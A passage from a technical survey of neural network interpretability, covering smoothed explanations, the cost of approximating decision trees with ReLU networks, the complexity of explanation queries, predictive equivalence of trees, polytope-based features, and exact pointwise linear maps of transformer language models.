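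The evidence on PVT is weak. The faithfulness correlation rises by only 0.014, about as much as chance could produce with 1,000 images, and monotonicity and sensitivity get slightly worse. PVT is also not a ReLU network, and its gates are already smooth, so smoothing may help it less. The inventor ran these tests, so the method still needs an independent comparison.

### What the smoothed weights describe

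The three ways of smoothing an existing network's explanation produce different objects:

- SmoothGrad, with enough samples, gives the gradient of the network's average output over a neighbourhood.
- β-smoothing gives the gradient of a different network. At (0, 0), the softplus copy of the toy network with β = 1 outputs 7.94 instead of 7.
- The softened backward pass generally does not give the gradient of any function.

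The toy network confirms the last point. For the gradient of any smooth function, the first component must change with x2 at the same rate as the second changes with x1. In the region where both units are on, the two rates differ by 12·s2′·(1 − s1), which is never zero. Here s1 and s2 are the soft gates, and s2′ is the slope of the second gate. Adding up the predicted changes along two routes between the same inputs can therefore give different totals.

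None of these vectors matches the weights stored in a leaf of the equivalent linear-leaf tree, and the difference can change which feature appears more influential. At (0, 0), it is x2 under the exact weights (−1, −2) but x1 under the softplus weights (−1.81, −1.19). A user who wants to know which rule the network applied needs the exact weights. A smoothed gradient may be more useful for questions about realistic changes to the input, provided the user knows how wide the smoothing is.

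### The price of copying a tree with a continuous score

A continuous score can closely approximate a decision tree's output only by rising steeply at the boundaries. Kumar measures how much weight this requires in ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of unlimited width. Each hidden unit contributes the length of its weight vector times the absolute value of its output weight, and biases are not counted. The Radon total variation seminorm of a function is the smallest total with which such a network can represent it. It is named after the Radon transform, which integrates a function over lines or hyperplanes.

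For a function of one input that is flat at both ends, the cost is the total amount by which its slope changes. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1 has a slope of 10. The slope changes from 0 to 10 and back to 0, so the cost is 20. A ramp of width 0.01 has a cost of 200. A hard step is the limit as the width shrinks to zero, so its cost is infinite. Kumar proves that the cost is also infinite for a hard axis-aligned tree with any number of inputs, if the tree outputs 1 inside a bounded set of boxes and 0 elsewhere.

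An infinite cost does not prevent a network from getting close. Good approximations exist, but their weights grow without limit as the error shrinks.

### Ramps and sigmoids in more than one dimension

Kumar next replaces every hard test on a path with a ramp and multiplies the ramps together. This makes the cost finite for functions of one input, but with more inputs the cost generally stays infinite, even though the function is now continuous.

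The reason is that a hidden unit in the first layer bends the output along an endless line (or hyperplane), while a smoothed box needs folds that stop at its corners. A single layer can only cut a fold short by adding more units, each of which adds another endless fold, and the total cost diverges. Kumar relies on a 2020 theorem by Ongie and colleagues, which says that a continuous piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region has infinite cost if its folds do not all run in the same direction.

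The theorem does not quite apply, because the product of two ramps is quadratic rather than linear at the corners where both are rising. The conclusion still seems right, since the straight edges of the box have the same endpoints.

A second hidden layer removes the problem. If r1 to r4 are ramps for the four sides of a rectangle, each equal to 1 on the inner side, then

max(0, r1 + r2 + r3 + r4 − 3)

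is 1 inside the rectangle and falls to 0 just outside it. Each ramp takes two ReLUs, so the whole function needs nine, all with finite weights. Kumar's result is therefore about shallow networks and does not apply to deep ones.

With sigmoids in place of ramps, the product is smooth, but Kumar proves that its seminorm is still infinite once it combines two tests at right angles. The cause lies far from the corners. The product of a sigmoid in x1 and a sigmoid in x2 has an edge along x1 = 0 that continues forever in the positive x2 direction but is missing in the negative direction, and the seminorm covers the whole infinite space. Real inputs usually have a limited range, and the function could fade smoothly to zero outside that range, which would make the seminorm finite. The result about sigmoids is therefore weaker in practice than it looks.

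### Gaussian smoothing

Kumar's third option averages the tree's output over normal noise with standard deviation σ, which rounds off the edges and corners together. This is the same averaging that SmoothGrad applies to gradients. (SmoothGrad itself would be useless on a hard tree, because every sampled gradient would be zero.)

The averaged tree has a finite cost, which Kumar bounds by a constant times

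√d · (√2·e/σ)^d · V,

where d is the number of inputs and V is the total volume of the boxes labelled 1. For a box with sides of length 1 and σ = 0.1, each additional input multiplies the bound by about 38.

This is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that the true value grows exponentially. Kumar's definition of the seminorm includes a factor that is divided by 2π for each added dimension, but the proof of the bound omits it. Including it would reduce the growth factor per input from about 38 to about 6 in this example.

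### Recovering a box with a threshold

Matching the tree's decisions is much easier than matching its 0-or-1 output. For a box that runs from l_j to u_j along each feature x_j, consider the score

s(x) = −[max(0, l_1 − x_1) + max(0, x_1 − u_1) + … + max(0, l_d − x_d) + max(0, x_d − u_d)].

The score s is 0 inside the box and negative outside it, so the rule "yes if s ≥ 0" recovers the box exactly. This takes at most 2d hidden units. Unlike the tree's output, the score keeps falling as the input moves away from the box.

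Kumar constructs a score that also stays close to 0 or 1. It is a product of smooth factors, one for each side of the box. Each factor equals 1 on the inner side and decays like exp(−λt) at a distance t beyond the edge, with a smooth join. The product is 1 inside the box and less than 1 outside, so a threshold of exactly 1 recovers the box. Raising λ makes the decay steeper and brings the score closer to the tree's output.

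If the data are spread evenly, the bound on the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/λ. The main term in the bound on the cost grows like λ^d, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the error bound would multiply this term by about 1,000.

Both scores recover the box only because the threshold equals their maximum value. Kumar's score is barely below 1 just outside the box, so a trained network that reproduced it with even a tiny error could misclassify many inputs. The theorem shows that a suitable score exists, but it does not guarantee that training will find one.

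In Kumar's experiments, single-layer networks learned to recognise a box in five dimensions from 100,000 random points. Half the sum of the squared weights, a stand-in for the cost, rose from 24.1 with 8 hidden units to 374.8 with 256. Kumar links this rise to the wider networks' better fit, but part of it may come from adding up more weights. Tuning the threshold on separate data also improved the match with the box without changing the network. Some improvement was to be expected, because the networks were trained to output 0 or 1, but the untuned threshold was 0 instead of 0.5.

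### Why locally constant networks escape the limit

These results do not conflict with Lee and Jaakkola's theorem that LCNs can equal any oblique tree, because Kumar's networks add up the continuous values of their hidden units, while an LCN uses only the units' on-or-off states.

For example, an LCN can represent a hard step at x = 0 with one hidden unit, z = x, and a table that returns 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Raising the weight from 1 to 100 would change nothing, because the unit would still switch at x = 0. Kumar's measure is infinite for this step, but the measure does not apply to a network with such a table.

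The smooth variant, ALCN, gives up this advantage, because its continuous output can imitate a hard split only with very large weights.

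## Whether a person can understand the equivalent tree

An exactly equivalent tree gives a list of tests for each prediction, and an algorithm can use the tree to answer questions that are hard to answer from the network's weights. But the tree can be exponentially larger than the network, and each test can involve thousands of features. Many different trees also compute the same function, so the tests in a given tree may not be the ones that matter for the decision.

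### Questions that an algorithm can answer

Consider a network with one hidden layer of two units that computes

f = max(0, x1) + max(0, x2)

and answers "yes" when f > 0. If each feature is either 0 or 1, the answer is yes when at least one of them is 1. One equivalent tree tests x1 first, returns yes if it is 1, and otherwise tests x2. The input (0, 1) fails the first test and passes the second, so the answer is yes.

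Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study four questions about such predictions. These are the answers for the input (0, 1):

- How few features must change to reverse the answer? One, because setting x2 to 0 is enough.
- Do certain feature values guarantee the answer by themselves? The value x2 = 1 does, so it is a "sufficient reason". The value x1 = 0 is not.
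- What is the smallest sufficient reason? It is x2 = 1.
- If only some features are known, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? If only x1 = 0 is known, one of the two ways does.

The difficulty of these questions depends on the type of model. A perceptron here is a single linear test, and "polynomial" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | ReLU network |
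|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Under standard assumptions, none of the other entries has a polynomial-time algorithm, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Every query in the table is therefore easier to answer for a tree than for a network, although finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a tree.

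A program can find the fewest input changes that reverse a tree's answer by working upwards from the leaves. It gives each leaf with the opposite answer a count of 0 and excludes leaves with the current answer. At each test, it adds 0 to the count from the branch that agrees with the input and 1 to the count from the other branch, then keeps the smaller total. This works because no path in these trees tests the same feature twice.

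Barceló and colleagues also find evidence that questions about shallow networks are easier to answer than questions about deep ones. Under a further assumption from complexity theory, and with weights of limited precision, finding a small change to the input that reverses the network's answer is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. They note that all these results concern the worst case, and they don't claim that complexity is the right measure of what people find interpretable.

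### Why converting first does not remove the difficulty

The trees in this comparison test one yes-or-no feature at a time, while a tree converted from a network uses oblique tests, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. A single oblique test is a perceptron, so counting completions is #P-complete even for a tree with one oblique test. A program can still approximate the count efficiently for one perceptron, but not for ReLU networks in general.

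Finding out whether any input reaches a leaf can be hard even with only two oblique tests. Suppose the features are 0 or 1, the weights w and the number b are whole numbers, and the tests are w·x ≥ b and w·x ≥ b + 1. An input passes the first test and fails the second exactly when the weights of the features that equal 1 add up to b. Deciding whether such an input exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. The molecular features that Lee and Jaakkola used for classification are also 0 or 1.

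Checking a sufficient reason is easier when features can take any real value. The check fixes the given features and tests whether any leaf with a different answer is still reachable, using the same linear programs that converters use for pruning. This takes one linear program per leaf, so it is practical for a tree with a few thousand leaves.

But the running time depends on the size of the tree, not the network. Unless P = NP, no program can convert every ReLU network into a single-feature tree in polynomial time, because such a program could also solve the NP-complete problem of finding the fewest changes in polynomial time.

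For example, a network with 20 yes-or-no features can detect whether an odd number of them are 1. If s is their sum, one hidden layer of 20 units is enough:

f = max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − … − 2·max(0, s − 19)

The parity function of 20 binary features is 1 when their sum s is odd and 0 when s is even. Changing any feature changes the output, so a single-feature tree must test all 20 on every path and needs 2^20 leaves, or about a million. An oblique tree can test s directly and find its value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, which takes 21 leaves and at most five tests on a path. Oblique tests can make a tree much smaller, but the fast algorithms that made single-feature trees attractive no longer apply.

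### How much there is to read

A path through a depth-12 tree over 2,048 features has 12 tests, each with 2,048 weights and a threshold, so the tests for one prediction contain 12 × 2,049 = 24,588 numbers.

Someone checking the path by hand could skip the weights of features that are 0. If a molecule contains 50 of the 2,048 substructures, the calculation uses 12 × 51 = 612 numbers. But to find out which missing substructure would change the prediction, the person would also need the other weights.

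Lee and Jaakkola include a picture of a tree they converted from a locally constant network trained on the HIV data. It has 16 leaves, so a full path would have four tests containing 8,196 numbers in total. At each node, they scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, then show only those with the largest absolute values. Each leaf shows how its predicted probability ranks among the 16, not the probability itself. They call the picture a "proof of concept" and say that a complete visualization would take some engineering effort.

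The picture can suggest which substructures matter, but a person can't use it to follow the tree reliably. If the ten largest weights at a node made up 30% of the total, for example, the other 2,038 could easily reverse the result of the test. Showing all the weights would fix this but would make the picture unreadable.

### What user studies have found

Experiments with people support the view that a model's size affects how easily they understand it, though the models tested were far smaller. In *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?*, Piltaver and colleagues (2016) had 69 people answer 98 questions about trees. The most important factor was how deep in the tree a person had to go to answer a question. This gives some support for judging a tree by the length of its paths as well as its total size.

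Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*. People answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, and larger models made the tasks harder. Because tables also beat single-feature trees, their advantage over oblique rules does not isolate the effect of oblique tests.

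An oblique test is a small linear model, so studies of linear models are also relevant. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict a model's estimate of an apartment's value. People who could see the model's weights did better with two features than with eight. But seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes. If eight weights are harder to use than two, a path with thousands is very unlikely to help anyone predict the network's output unaided.

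### Reordering the units

A converter can test units from the same layer in any order, so even a small equivalent tree is only one of several. For the two-unit network above, with real-valued features and after merging leaves with the same answer, the two trees are:

- If x1 > 0, return yes. Otherwise, return yes if x2 > 0 and no if not.
- If x2 > 0, return yes. Otherwise, return yes if x1 > 0 and no if not.

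For the input (−1, 2), the first tree gives the explanation "x1 is not positive and x2 is positive", while the second gives only "x2 is positive". Both trees come from the same network, which provides no reason to prefer one order over the other.

The order in which the tree tests units can also change its depth. Suppose a layer has one input and seven units, with z = x − 1, x − 2, ..., x − 7. Testing them in order from x − 1 to x − 7, and skipping tests whose results are already known, gives a longest path of seven tests. Starting with x − 4 and repeatedly halving the range gives three tests on every path. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and a converter can use a different order on each branch.

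### Redundant tests

In the first of the two trees, the path for (−1, 2) contains a test that the explanation does not need, because x2 > 0 guarantees a yes whatever x1 is. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the explanation it contains, even in the smallest possible tree for a function. They also found redundant tests in textbook examples and in trees from algorithms that guarantee an optimal sparse tree.

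A simple way to shorten an explanation is to remove its conditions one at a time, putting a condition back if the remaining ones no longer rule out every leaf with a different answer. This takes polynomial time for single-feature trees. No further condition can be removed from the resulting explanation, but it may not be the smallest one, so this does not conflict with the NP-completeness result.

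Redundancy can be severe in a converted network. When the toy network's output f = a2 − a1 is turned into a class by testing f > 0, the converted tree has four tests and five leaves. At the input (1, 1), the path is

x1 − x2 + 1 > 0, −3x2 + 8 > 0, and −x1 − 2x2 + 7 > 0.

The last condition, which is the same as x1 + 2x2 < 7, is enough by itself to make f positive. If the first unit is on, x2 is less than x1 + 1, and the last condition then gives x2 < 8/3. The second unit is therefore also on, so f = 7 − x1 − 2x2, which is positive. If the first unit is off, x2 is at least x1 + 1, and the last condition then gives x1 < 5/3. Then −4x1 + x2 + 4 is at least 5 − 3x1, so it is positive, the second unit is on, and f is positive again.

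In fact, the whole classifier is equivalent to a tree with just two tests:

- If x1 + 2x2 < 7, return class 1.
- Otherwise, return class 1 if 4x1 − x2 < 4 and class 0 if not.

The smaller tree omits the converted tree's root test, x1 − x2 + 1 > 0. That test determines whether the network's first unit is on, but a person doesn't need it to know which inputs get which class. The smaller tree is better for predicting the class, while the converted tree is better for following the network's internal steps. Both trees are exact, so exactness alone can't determine which one is the explanation.

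### Predictive equivalence

Two trees are predictively equivalent if they give the same answer for every input. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, measured how common this is among trees learned directly from data. For each of four datasets, they listed all the trees of depth 3 or less that scored nearly as well as the best one, using a score that combined errors with a penalty for each leaf. They then counted the different functions these trees computed. The table shows averages over five splits of the data. The middle column leaves out trees with a final split that gives the same answer on both sides.

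| Dataset | All near-optimal trees | Without pointless final splits | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

On average, each function appeared in roughly five to twelve forms, even though the trees were very shallow.

The choice among equivalent trees affects some measures of feature importance. Gini importance credits a feature for how well its tests separate the classes. Suppose the answer is yes only when two features are both 1, and each is independently 1 half the time. The feature tested second gets twice as much credit as the feature tested first, so swapping the tests reverses the ranking. Methods that use only the predictions, such as SHAP, give the same importances for both trees.

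McTavish and colleagues propose replacing the tree with a minimal list of conditions for each answer. For the two-unit network, the list for yes is "x1 > 0 or x2 > 0", and the conditions can be checked in any order. This also helps when data are missing. If x1 is unknown and x2 is 2, a person following the first tree can't get past the root, but the list still gives yes. In tests where each feature was missing half the time, this approach could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many examples as following paths through the tree.

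*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) raises two objections to this method. The method starts by finding every minimal condition that guarantees an answer, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct trees with 6r + 3 nodes that have at least 2^r such conditions. The software that McTavish and colleagues used took 46 minutes on a tree with 39 nodes and had not finished after about 42 hours on one with 45.

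The other objection is that a function can have several equally short lists. If the software does not always choose the same one, it can wrongly report that two equivalent trees are different. McTavish and colleagues' proof avoids this by requiring sorted inputs and a deterministic program, so the theorem is correct. But Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that determinism is hard to guarantee in practice.

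Their alternative compares the trees directly by pairing each path in one tree with every path in the other that leads to a different answer, then checking whether any input could follow both. If no input can, the trees are equivalent. On trees with 1,203 nodes, this took 3.7 seconds. The same kind of check handles missing data and finds explanations with no redundant features, so none of these tasks requires the minimal list. A person may still want the list because it is short and easy to read.

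Both approaches are harder to apply to a converted network. The tree of a 12-unit network can have 4,095 different tests, and McTavish and colleagues' method would turn each one into a separate yes-or-no variable. The software they used is known to be slow with more than eight variables. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev say that their path comparison extends to tests on several features only in restricted cases. Real-valued features are one manageable case, because a linear program can check whether two oblique paths share an input. But comparing two trees with 4,096 leaves each could mean checking up to 16.8 million pairs of paths.

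### Using a very small network

One way to get a readable tree is to keep the network small. The tree for a classifier with four features, three hidden units in one layer and one output has at most seven tests on the hidden units. Each test has four weights and a threshold, so a person has up to 35 numbers to read, plus up to eight final tests on the sign of the output. The one-unit controller for MountainCar is even simpler and reduces to a rule about the direction of the car.

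The converted tree is still exact, but a small network may not perform well enough. On some control tasks in Orfanos and Lelis's experiments, policies with six hidden units earned much lower rewards than policies with 32.

If a small model is accurate enough, it may be easier to train a tree directly than to train a network and then explain it. McTavish and colleagues cite research showing that simple trees can compete with more complicated ones when the outcomes in the data are noisy, and that a well-optimised single tree can perform nearly as well as an ensemble.

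### Making the tests sparse

Another approach is to use fewer features in each test. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali (2018) use their TAO algorithm to train sparse oblique trees in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*. When TAO retrains the linear test at a node, it can add a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which drives many to exactly zero. If each test used ten features, a path of 12 tests would have 132 numbers instead of 24,588.

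A sparse tree trained on the original data is itself the model, so it does not have to match a network, but it may be less accurate than one. For example, TAO scored below the locally constant network on all four molecular classification datasets in Lee and Jaakkola's comparison.

A sparse tree can also imitate a trained network, but generally only approximately. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees: A Tool to Understand and Manipulate Neural Net Features*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov replaced the final layers of image classifiers with sparse oblique trees. These trees are much smaller because they test the network's internal features instead of pixels, but a person still has to work out what each feature represents.

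Deleting the small weights from an exact tree makes it approximate. An input near a boundary can end up on the wrong branch, and in a tree with constant leaves its output can then change completely.

### Training a network to resemble a small tree

Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sparsity: Tree Regularization of Deep Models for Interpretability*, change the network's training instead. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the network's predictions and measure the average number of tests the tree applies to an example. The training objective penalises this number, so the network learns a function that a small tree can approximate.

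Fitting a tree is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot use the penalty directly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate the average path length from the first network's weights, and used the gradient of that estimate. They applied the method to recurrent networks, including models for treating sepsis and HIV, and found that it gave smaller trees than standard penalties on the weights did, at similar accuracy.

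The resulting tree can be short and use one feature per test, which the user studies suggest people can handle. But it only approximates the network, which usually has many more linear regions than the tree has leaves, and the two can disagree on some inputs. Wu and colleagues therefore report how often the tree's predictions match the network's.

Suppose the tree and the network give the same answer on 95% of examples. For the other 5%, the tree explains an answer that the network did not give. A program can detect these cases by running both models, but it cannot then explain the network's answers, and these may be the unusual cases for which a person most wants an explanation. Using only the tree to make predictions would remove the mismatch but lose any extra accuracy the network provided.

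## Linear regions in large image and language models

Nobody can write out the full tree for a large ReLU network, but the activation pattern and local linear model for a single input are easy to compute. Researchers can also compare the patterns of two inputs without listing the regions between them. Some have therefore proposed using groups of neighbouring regions as units for describing large image and language models. But today's language models are not piecewise linear, and each exact linear map that researchers have extracted from them holds only at a single input.

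### Why single units and directions can mislead

Researchers who study how a network works internally often look for the features its parts represent, such as dog noses or car wheels. The simplest part to examine is a single hidden unit, but many units respond to unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A unit in the language model GPT-2 Medium responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

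The usual alternative is to treat a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer. On this view, the direction of a layer's activation vector represents the feature, and the vector's length represents how strongly the feature is present. A layer can represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so features interfere with each other.

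ReLUs can suppress this interference. Suppose unit A responds to cat ears, clock faces and car wheels, and unit B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later "car" unit could compute max(0, A + B − 1.5). A car wheel sets both A and B to 1, so the car unit outputs 0.5. A cat ear sets only A to 1, so the car unit outputs 0.

The same threshold makes a direction's effect depend on its strength. If A rises to 2 while B stays at 0, the direction is unchanged, but the car unit turns on for a picture of a cat. Black and colleagues saw a similar change in InceptionV1. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. Treating features as directions is not enough to predict how strong an activation can get before its meaning changes.

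### Groups of regions as units

Black and colleagues propose that the boundaries of linear regions set this limit. They treat the activations of one hidden layer as the input and record which of the later units are on. The regions then divide that layer's activation space, which has 40,768 dimensions for one late layer of InceptionV1. They call the regions polytopes and the on/off patterns spline codes.

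A single region is too small to be a useful unit. But two neighbouring regions differ in the state of only one hidden unit, so their affine maps are similar unless that unit has unusually large weights. Black and colleagues therefore measure how far apart two regions are by counting the units whose states differ, which is the Hamming distance between the patterns. They suggest that a feature corresponds to a group of nearby regions with similar maps, and they test three predictions:

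1. A direction with several meanings overlaps several groups of regions, each with one meaning.
2. Region boundaries are denser between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class.
3. When a hidden activation vector is scaled, the predicted class tends to change where boundaries are dense.

### What the experiments found

To test the first prediction, they clustered nearby activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small and inspected the examples in each cluster. Most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal. Clustering the on-off patterns also produced meaningful clusters, even though these patterns don't include activation sizes. In GPT-2 Small, one cluster contained "http" and "https", another contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials, and a third contained decimal points in numbers.

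This is weak evidence for treating regions as units. Black and colleagues point out that small enough areas should have one meaning in any network that computes a fairly smooth function. In addition, GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth activation, so its on-off patterns do not define regions where the network is exactly linear. The patterns show only that the signs of the z values carry a lot of information.

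In the same experiments, Black and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method for finding common components in data, to extract 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 Small. Most of these directions also had one meaning, and the same procedure found such directions in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues conclude that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer.

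To test the second prediction, they divided the Hamming distance between two images' patterns by the ordinary distance between their activations. This ratio estimates the density of boundaries, meaning the number per unit of distance. In the trained InceptionV1, the density was higher between images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically significant (p ≈ 4·10^−46), and it grew in layers closer to the output. An untrained network did not show this difference, so training affects where the boundaries lie.

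The third prediction had less support. As Black and colleagues scaled an activation vector, boundaries were densest about halfway between zero and the vector's normal length. Beyond the normal length, boundaries were sparse, but the predicted class still changed often. Boundaries therefore seem to mark only the lowest strength at which a direction keeps its meaning. They do not explain what happens when activations are scaled up, as in the cougar example.

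The predicted class can also change without the input crossing a region boundary, since one region can contain several classes. If scaling a vector by t gives two classes scores of 2t and t + 3, the first class overtakes the second at t = 3, even if every hidden unit keeps its state.

### Directions that hold across regions

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* objects that the directional view never required the whole network to be linear, because researchers look for meaningful directions after a nonlinear step, and the nonlinearities convert one set of these directions into another. The commenter adds that every ReLU network operates on polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence does not make them useful for interpretation. The comparisons with untrained networks answer part of this objection by showing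 that training arranges the boundaries, but they do not show that regions explain more than directions do.

Sharkey replies in the discussion that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through the origin, scaling an activation vector never moves it across one, so the polytopes are essentially directions. Removing the −1.5 from the car unit would make its boundary pass through the origin, but the unit would then respond to cat ears at any strength.

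The two views differ most clearly on the effects of interventions. If a feature is a direction shared by many regions, adding more of that direction to the activations should have a similar effect in most contexts. Researchers use this technique, called steering, to change what a language model writes. If the feature instead depends on the region, steering should fail once the activations have crossed enough region boundaries.

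Much of the evidence favours the view that models represent high-level properties as directions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a central finding of recent research that many of these properties are represented approximately linearly, though it also cites studies in which refusal and truthfulness take up several dimensions.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives a counterexample, a model that represents the position of a car on a mountain. Moving the model's activations in a straight line from one position to another produced garbled output in between. Some lines also passed through the activation for a third position, so the car appeared to teleport. So a single direction cannot represent position in this model. But the result does not specifically support linear regions, because it would also occur if the positions lay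 along a curve in activation space.

Directions are therefore the better starting point, since one direction can cover a huge number of regions. Regions might still help identify where a direction stops working, but the evidence from InceptionV1 only partly supports this. Black and colleagues also acknowledge that clustering assigns each activation to one cluster, so it cannot describe a picture of a dog beside a car as a combination of two features. They are unsure whether the benefits of their approach outweigh its drawbacks. Later work on the geometry of language models includes *From Directions to Regions* (2026), by Shafran and colleagues, and *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026).

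### Why a transformer is not piecewise linear

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector called an embedding. Each layer exchanges information between tokens through a step called attention, then processes every token's vector with a small feed-forward network. The weight matrices and additions are linear, but three other operations are not piecewise linear.

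The first is normalisation, which keeps the vectors at a standard size. A common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. For (3, 4), this divisor is about 3.54, and the result is (0.85, 1.13). The vector (6, 8) gives the same result, because its entries and its divisor are both twice as large. Since the divisor varies smoothly with the input, RMSNorm is not affine in any region.

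Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of "value" vectors, which are linear functions of the tokens' current vectors. To get the weights, the model multiplies two other linear functions, the queries and keys, and applies a softmax to the resulting scores. Replacing the softmax with a piecewise linear function would not make attention piecewise linear, because the scores are products of queries and keys, and the weights multiply the values.

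The third operation is the activation inside the feed-forward network. ReLU multiplies its input z by 0 or 1, while Swish multiplies z by a sigmoid of z and GELU uses a similar S-shaped gate. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, which multiplies the Swish of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. Even with ReLU in place of Swish, this product would be quadratic wherever the ReLU was on.

A tree with finitely many linear leaves can therefore only approximate such a model over a continuous range of embeddings. Black and colleagues mention that regions can be extended to smooth activations by giving each unit a probability of being on and averaging the corresponding affine maps. For Swish at z = 1, the gate is 0.731, so the average is 0.731·z + 0.269·0. This gives the correct output at z = 1, but the gate changes with z.

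### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies this kind of freezing to a whole language model. Each operation in the model multiplies a vector by something that depends on the input, such as a gate, an attention weight or one over a normalisation divisor. If these factors are held constant, the rest is linear. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on a sequence of tokens and keep the divisors, attention weights and gates that it computes.
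2. Treat these numbers as constants when calculating gradients. In attention, only the value vectors can still vary. In SwiGLU, the Swish factor is constant and the other weighted sum can vary.
3. Differentiate the model's final vector, from which it predicts the next token, with respect to each input embedding. This gives one matrix per token.
4. Multiply each embedding by its matrix and add the results.

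For k tokens with embeddings x_1 to x_k and matrices J_1 to J_k, the final vector is

y = J_1·x_1 + J_2·x_2 + … + J_k·x_k.

There is no intercept because the linear layers in these models have no biases. The freezing affects only the gradient calculation, so the model's predictions do not change. Golden builds on 2019 work by Mohan and colleagues on ReLU networks that remove noise from images. When such a network has no biases, multiplying its ordinary Jacobian by the input already gives the exact output.

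In a transformer, multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input does not reproduce the output. For example, RMSNorm's output stays the same when the input (3, 4) is scaled by any positive number, so the derivative in that direction is zero and the ordinary Jacobian multiplied by (3, 4) gives (0, 0). If the divisor is frozen at 3.54, its value for this input, multiplying by the Jacobian just divides the input by 3.54, which gives the correct output, (0.85, 1.13).

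Golden tested the method on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Mistral Ministral and OLMo 2. The largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The journal version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), adds tests with 64-bit numbers on models of up to 14 billion parameters. These are the approximate errors relative to the size of the output:

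| Precision | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 10^−3 |
| 32-bit | 10^−6 |
| 64-bit | 10^−14 |

The error shrinks as the numbers become more precise, as it should if only rounding separates the linear map from the model.

### Exact at one input

Unlike the local linear model of a ReLU region, Golden's matrices are exact only for the sequence that produced them. The journal version therefore replaces "locally" linear with the more accurate "pointwise" linear.

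The frozen map also need not give the correct rate of change at its own input. At z = 1, Swish outputs 0.731 and has a slope of 0.928, but the frozen map's slope is 0.731. If z rises to 1.1, the output rises to 0.825. The frozen map predicts 0.804, while the tangent line at z = 1 predicts 0.824. The tangent line also reproduces the output exactly at z = 1, because it has an intercept. So Golden's finding that the ordinary Jacobian fails to reproduce the output applies only when the intercept is left out. The advantage of the frozen map is that it divides the whole output among the input tokens.

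That division depends on which factors the method freezes. Suppose a single SwiGLU unit computes Swish(x1)·x2 on the input (1, 2), giving 1.462. Golden's rule freezes Swish(x1) at 0.731 and gives the map 0.731·x2, which attributes the whole output to x2. Freezing the sigmoid gate and x2 instead gives 1.462·x1, which attributes the whole output to x1. Both maps are exact at (1, 2). The true gradient there, (1.855, 0.731), gives weight to both features.

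Attention raises the same problem. A word can affect a prediction by changing which other words the model attends to, but the frozen map holds the attention weights fixed. It shows what information the model passed along but not why. The tiny reconstruction errors confirm that the algebra is right, but they are not evidence for this explanation over other maps that are exact at the same input.

Golden argues that it matters less for language models whether the frozen map holds for nearby inputs, because the inputs are always embeddings of real tokens, not arbitrary points between them. But people often want to know what would happen if one word were different, and the frozen map can't be used to predict that. They have to run the model on the new sequence and compute new matrices.

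### Reading the maps and steering with them

For Llama 3.2 3B, the matrix for each token is 3,072 by 3,072, or about 9.4 million entries. The eight matrices for an eight-token input have about 75 million entries in total and took around ten seconds to compute on one GPU. Golden summarises each matrix using the singular value decomposition, which splits it into parts that each map one input direction to one output direction, with a singular value that gives the part's strength.

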